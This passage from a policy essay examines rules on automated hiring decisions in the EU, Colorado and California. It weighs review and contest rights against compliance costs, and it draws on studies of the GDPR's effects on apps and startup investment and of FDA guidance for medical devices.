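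Uncertainty itself caused the delay. According to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, technical standards, official guidance and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were all running late. Keeping the August date would have preserved stability, but employers would have had to comply with duties that nobody had fully explained. Postponing was probably the better choice, but it gave employers less reason to believe the next deadline, because in both Colorado and the EU an employer that ignored the original one spent less than one that prepared for it.

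A separate proposal would change Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule on solely automated decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording. It would have made two changes:

1. Instead of giving people a right not to be subject to such decisions, Article 22 would say that organisations may make them only if an exception applies.
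2. An organisation could use the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision instead.

The first change would have had little effect, because the EU's Court of Justice already treats the right as a ban with exceptions. The second would have mattered to the employer with 10,000 applications. That employer can rely on the contract exception only if automated decisions are "necessary". The 2018 guidance from Europe's data protection authorities suggests that they may be necessary when an employer gets tens of thousands of applications, so an employer with 10,000 can't be sure the exception applies. Under the Commission's wording, recruiters' ability to read the applications would not by itself have ruled it out.

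The Commission justified the change as a way to provide greater legal certainty, and it would have done so on this point. But the change kept the word "necessary" without specifying what else the word would then require, and it did not clarify "solely". It would also have settled the doubt entirely in the deployer's favour, although the opposite rule, that automated rejection is never necessary when a recruiter could read the application, would provide just as much certainty.

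The Council, which represents national governments, dropped the Commission's rewording of Article 22 in its draft of 20 February 2026. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the deletion in *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October, and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* lists the main changes without mentioning Article 22. Negotiations with Parliament can't start until Parliament settles its own position, which it had not done by 22 October. In *Ranking*, the Austrian privacy group noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments from members of Parliament to the package's privacy provisions. The present Article 22 therefore remains in force, but the Commission's version could still return in the negotiations.

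### Whose certainty?

Affected people have their own versions of the four questions. A rejected applicant needs to know whether they have a right, what they will get if they use it, whether using it could harm them, and whether it will still exist when they need it. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, Berjon argues that businesses and citizens both rely on legible rules, dependable protections and predictable enforcement.

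Applicants usually learn about changes to the law later than employers, who have lawyers to track those changes. On 8 June 2026, Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) reported that readers would have a right to appeal from 30 June, but Governor Polis had signed an act replacing that law on 14 May. An applicant who relied on the article and asked for a review in July would have had no right to one under either act.

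Measures that help deployers don't automatically help affected people. The ICO credits its guidance with a high share of any improvement in deployers' certainty, but only a low share of any gain in public trust or reduction in harm. Trust and harm depend mostly on what deployers do once they know the rules.

Sometimes more protection for one side means less for the other. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, notes that Uber drivers have used the GDPR's right of access to defend their rights at work. The Commission proposed to let organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A company might use that to refuse a request from a driver collecting evidence for a lawsuit over lost income. The Council's February draft gives the driver more protection because the company would have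 to demonstrate an abusive intention.

Precise wording helps both sides only if both can check the facts it depends on. A business in California knows its own revenue, but a rejected applicant may have no way to find out whether it exceeds $28 million. Applicants would find it even harder to judge whether a review is "commercially reasonable", because they would have to know what it costs the employer and how many other people have asked for one. Both the applicant and the employer can check a 45-day deadline for the review by counting the days.

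## Whether these tools slow innovation

Businesses often object that rules on automated decisions "stifle innovation", which can mean four things. A company can know what a rule requires and still decide that complying would cost too much.

| Meaning | Example in hiring | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer new products | A developer abandons a new screening tool | Launches before and after the rule, compared with a market the rule doesn't cover |
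| Slower adoption | An employer sorts applications by hand for two more years | When similar employers inside and outside the rule's scope start using the software |
| Fewer small firms | Only large developers can afford to comply | Entry, closures and market share by size of firm |
| Different products | Developers stop selling face analysis and sell skills tests | What the products do, as well as how many there are |

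A rule could halve the number of screening tools on sale and still speed up adoption, if employers trusted the remaining ones more. A shift towards different products may also be what lawmakers wanted.

### How the tools could hinder or help

Human review takes staff time. If an employer rejects 10,000 applicants, 5% of them ask for a review and each review takes 30 minutes, its recruiters spend 250 hours on reviews. At $50 an hour, that costs $12,500, or $1.25 per rejected applicant.

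The 250 hours of reviews use up half the time the software saved, since reading the same 10,000 applications for three minutes each would have taken 500 hours. If 10% of people asked for a review, the employer would save no time. The employer can't easily predict that share, since appeal rates in American health insurance range from 0.3% to 18% depending on the kind of decision.

A developer might decide not to sell its tool where rejected applicants can ask how it works, because the answers could expose trade secrets. Businesses also raised this concern in Colorado. California's final rules let businesses leave trade secrets out of the advance notice and their answers to individual requests. This protects developers, but applicants may get vaguer explanations.

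Codes of conduct can favour the companies that write them. If a hiring code required developers to test every tool on the records of 5,000 past recruits, an established developer could comply at once, but a newcomer with a better method might not have the records.

But a code can also help new developers. Without one, a cautious employer may buy only from well-known developers, but an independent check gives the employer a reason to consider an unknown developer. Reviews and challenges can reveal a fault, such as a tool misreading career breaks, while it is still cheap to fix. And when the law is clear about what counts as human involvement, employers can adopt a tool without waiting for a court to decide.

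### California's cost estimates

The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024), the state's privacy regulator, estimated that its draft rules on automated decisions would cost businesses $835 million in the first year. It calculated this in three steps:

1. It assumed that each business would need 240 to 360 hours to comply, or four to six hours a day for 60 working days.
2. It valued that time at a software developer's wage of $91.14 an hour, which gave $21,874 to $32,810 per business.
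3. It didn't know how many businesses the rules would affect, so it averaged three guesses: 25%, 50% and 100% of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law.

The agency estimated the hours using its own judgement, based partly on what industry experts had said about other parts of the package. The estimate has no separate figure for human review, so it doesn't show what appeals would cost.

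Business groups, legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom pressed the agency to scale back the rules, and its board narrowed them in May 2025. LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules* reports that the first-year estimate fell to $143 million and that 90% of the businesses originally covered no longer had to comply. The 90% figure is based on the highest of three original guesses at how many businesses were covered. Compared with the average of the three, the number covered fell by 83%.

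The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* puts the number of businesses still covered at 5,233. Dividing $143 million by 5,233 gives about $27,300 per business, the same average as before. The agency therefore cut the total by exempting businesses, and compliance became no cheaper for the rest.

On these figures, fixed costs are a bigger problem for small employers than reviews are.

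| Cost per refusal | 10,000 refusals | 100 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| First-year compliance, at $27,300 | $2.73 | $273 |
| Reviews, at the rates in the example | $1.25 | $1.25 |

California exempts many small businesses altogether, which avoids the worst of this. A small developer may still have to help its larger customers comply.

The California Chamber of Commerce thought the agency's original estimate was far too low. Its *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) summarises an analysis by Capitol Matrix Consulting, which concluded that the losses in jobs and tax revenue would be at least double the agency's figure. The firm also argued that a 7% rise in California's GDP would be worth $400 billion a year by 2036, so a policy that stifled even a small fraction of adoption would cost tens of billions.

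The rules would cost $20 billion a year only if they prevented 5% of that gain. They might, but the calculation assumes the effect on adoption, which is what the two sides disagree about. The analysis also dates from November 2024, before the agency exempted most of the businesses.

After the California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed its rules, CalChamber (2025) called the agency's economic analysis "paper-thin" and complained that the agency had conceded tens of thousands of job losses. The agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* predicts 92,000 lost jobs in 2028, but also 358,000 new ones in 2037. Both figures cover a larger package of privacy rules, in which cybersecurity audits account for 71% of the ten-year cost and the rules on automated decisions for only 9%, or $448 million.

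The package's projected benefits are no better guide. IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* reports benefits of $282 billion over ten years against costs of $4.8 billion, but all of the quantified benefit comes from reducing cybercrime through audits and risk assessments. The agency estimated the cost of the rules on automated decisions but had no data with which to estimate their benefits.

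The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote that substantive regulation "can be expected to induce innovation", because companies that can't continue an existing practice will look for alternatives. It also expected high initial costs to discourage other investment for a time. Both effects are plausible, but its statement includes no measurements of either.

The final rules drew criticism from both sides. ICLE (2025), a law and economics research centre, warned that they were still broad enough to stifle innovation, especially in small and medium-sized businesses. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* called the package "gutted". Supporters of stronger rules told LAist that employers could avoid the final rules by claiming that a tool only advises people. If so, only the honest employers among the 5,233 would pay the cost of complying.

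### Apps after the GDPR

Forecasts can't show whether companies gave up on products. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tried to measure this by tracking 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The GDPR took effect midway through, in May 2018.

Before the law took effect, about 100,000 apps disappeared from the store each quarter. In the quarter when it took effect, 600,000 did. About a third of all available apps disappeared around that time, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%.

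Few people used the apps that disappeared, which had an average combined market share of 3.3%. The missing new apps probably mattered more, because developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed. Roughly 50 of every 1,000 new apps reached 100,000 installations within a year. If developers had known which ones would, they could have dropped 472 of the other 950 and still launched all 50. Instead, the number of apps that became this popular fell by 40%, equivalent to a drop from 50 to 30.

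Janßen and colleagues estimated that the lower rate of entry would cut the value people get from apps by about a third in the long run. The estimate doesn't include the benefits of better privacy. The share of new apps asking for at least one privacy-sensitive permission fell from about 50% to 44%, although part of the fall continued an earlier trend.

The study's main weakness is that it has no unaffected group for comparison, because the GDPR covers anyone who processes EU residents' data, wherever they are based. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared. For developers in six distant countries, including India and Japan, the share ranged from 38% to 50%. These similar rates suggest that either the law or something else affected developers everywhere.

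One possible explanation for the jump is Google's removal of outdated and low-quality apps, but Janßen and colleagues reply that Google changed its policies too early or too late to account for it. However, the number of apps in Apple's store fell by only about a tenth in the quarters after the GDPR took effect, and a law that made a third of apps unviable should have shrunk Apple's store more than that. The fall in new apps is better evidence, because it was about as large on Apple's store as on Google's. But that fall began before the law took effect, which could mean either that developers anticipated the change or that the app market was maturing.

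The researchers also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in 11 had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the market, so it may understate the effect. But developers who dislike a law may blame it for apps they would have dropped anyway.

Limits on data don't necessarily change products in the way people expect. When Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps, many in the industry thought developers would charge users instead of showing ads. PPC Land's *Apple ATT shifted 0.07% of apps to paid downloads, four-year study finds* describes a July 2026 paper by Reinhold Kesler, who also worked on the GDPR study. Kesler followed 580,000 apps for four years and found that almost none switched to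 paid downloads and that data collection increased. A law with penalties might have a different effect from Apple's requirement, which is a company policy.

### Investment in new companies

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared investment in young technology companies in the EU with investment in the United States and the rest of the world, before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Afterward, EU companies got fewer deals and raised less money relative to the others. The effect was strongest for newer companies, those whose business depended on data, and those selling to consumers.

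Reports differ on how much European startup investment fell after GDPR. DCI's *Analysis GDPR Data Regulation Hurts EU Economic Growth*, an advocacy group's press release about an analysis by Jia and Wagman, reports 26.1% fewer deals a month and 33.8% less money per deal. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR* cites the published article for a relative drop of 36%.

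Comparisons of this kind can exaggerate the EU's loss if investors move their money from the EU to the group it is compared with. Suppose the EU and the United States each have 100 deals a month, and the law leads investors to move ten of them from the EU to the United States. The EU has lost 10% of its deals, but it now has 18% fewer than the United States (90 against 110). *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that American investors cut back in the EU after May 2018, and that investors shifted towards companies closer to home.

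An American competitor's ability to raise money makes no difference to a European founder who can't, but it matters a lot in judging whether the world gets fewer new products. The results also cover only a short period, and investment is an input to innovation rather than an output.

### Guidance for medical devices

The best evidence that regulators can help innovators concerns medical devices in the United States, where companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling high-risk products. In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, Stern (2017) found that the first company to bring a new kind of device to the FDA waited 7.2 months (34%) longer for approval than later entrants. This delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market.

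The first company to seek approval for a new kind of device may wait longer because regulators need time to understand the technology, or because the company has to guess what evidence they want. Stern found little connection between approval times and uncertainty about the technology, but more support for the second explanation. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* describes how Stern looked at nine devices for which the FDA had published formal guidance. Once companies knew what an application should contain and how the FDA would evaluate it, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months.

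Nine devices is a small sample. The FDA may also tend to publish guidance once it understands a product well, in which case approvals would have become quicker anyway. Still, the size of the change suggests that uncertainty about procedure can delay approval considerably, even when the safety standard stays the same.

Easing the requirements themselves can also help. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023) compared established device types whose rules the FDA had relaxed with types whose rules it hadn't. Relaxing the rules led to more and better new technologies, mostly from smaller firms and those with less regulatory experience. It also brought in new firms and lowered the prices of procedures that used the devices. Stern's results support clearer guidance and Rogers's support lighter requirements, so a regulator that cares about innovation has reason to consider both.

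### Why these studies don't measure review or contest rights

The GDPR introduced or strengthened many duties on the same day, including rules on consent, security, access to data and deletion, with large fines for breaking them. Article 22 is one of its 99 articles. A similar rule had applied in the EU since the 1995 directive, so this part of the law probably changed less in 2018 than other parts. Most apps also don't make significant decisions about anyone, so a torch app's loss of advertising income, for example, doesn't show how much it costs to give rejected job applicants a review.

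The medical device studies have a different limitation. They concern permission to sell a product, which employers and developers don't normally need for hiring software. A right to contest instead imposes costs after the product is in use, each time someone complains.

Colorado's law could provide a better test. Researchers could record when employers there adopt or abandon screening software, and compare them with employers in neighbouring states before and after January 2027. The suspension of enforcement may weaken any effect, and the study would measure only the combined effect of notices, corrections and reviews. California's revenue threshold is less useful, because a business that crosses it becomes subject to the state's whole privacy law.

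Surveys are easier to run, but their results are harder to trust because companies lobbying against a rule have a reason to exaggerate its cost, and vendors of compliance software have a reason to overstate how many companies need help.

### Better tools delayed and bad tools removed

One argument against mandatory review is that it keeps slower and less accurate human methods in use. The argument applies most clearly to laws that require a person to make every decision. If hiring software is more accurate than recruiters, their changes will often make its decisions worse, and an employer that must pay recruiters to read every application anyway has little reason to buy better software. The delay also harms applicants. If a new tool would reject 400 suitable applicants a year instead of 700, another 300 suitable people lose their chance of an interview each year an employer waits.

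This argument is much weaker against review on request. In the review example, 95% of refused people don't ask for a review, so the software's decisions about them stand without further work.

Supporters of review reply that some products survive only because nobody corrects their errors, and that losing those products does no harm. Suppose a tool saves an employer 500 hours of recruiters' time, worth $25,000, but wrongly rejects 300 more applicants than the recruiters would have. If those applicants lose an average of $100 each, the total loss is $30,000. The employer still gains, because the applicants bear the loss. If the employer had to compensate them, it would drop the tool, and people as a whole would be $5,000 better off.

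This is a good argument for getting rid of that particular tool, but a rule may burden accurate tools too. The $27,300 that California expects a business to spend in the first year is the same whether its tool is accurate or not. That would exceed the benefit of a tool that saved $25,000 that year and made no extra mistakes.

Among apps available just before the GDPR took effect, 30% of those asking for privacy-sensitive permissions disappeared within a quarter, compared with 16% of the others. The losses were therefore heavier among the apps the law most targeted. But fewer new apps were launched, and people would have wanted many of those that never appeared.

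Costs that rise with the number of mistakes fall more heavily on employers whose tools make more of them. Review costs work this way to some extent, if people with good cases are more likely to ask for a review. Compensation for each successful challenge works better, because an employer whose tool makes few mistakes pays little. However, an employer can also pay less by making challenges difficult.
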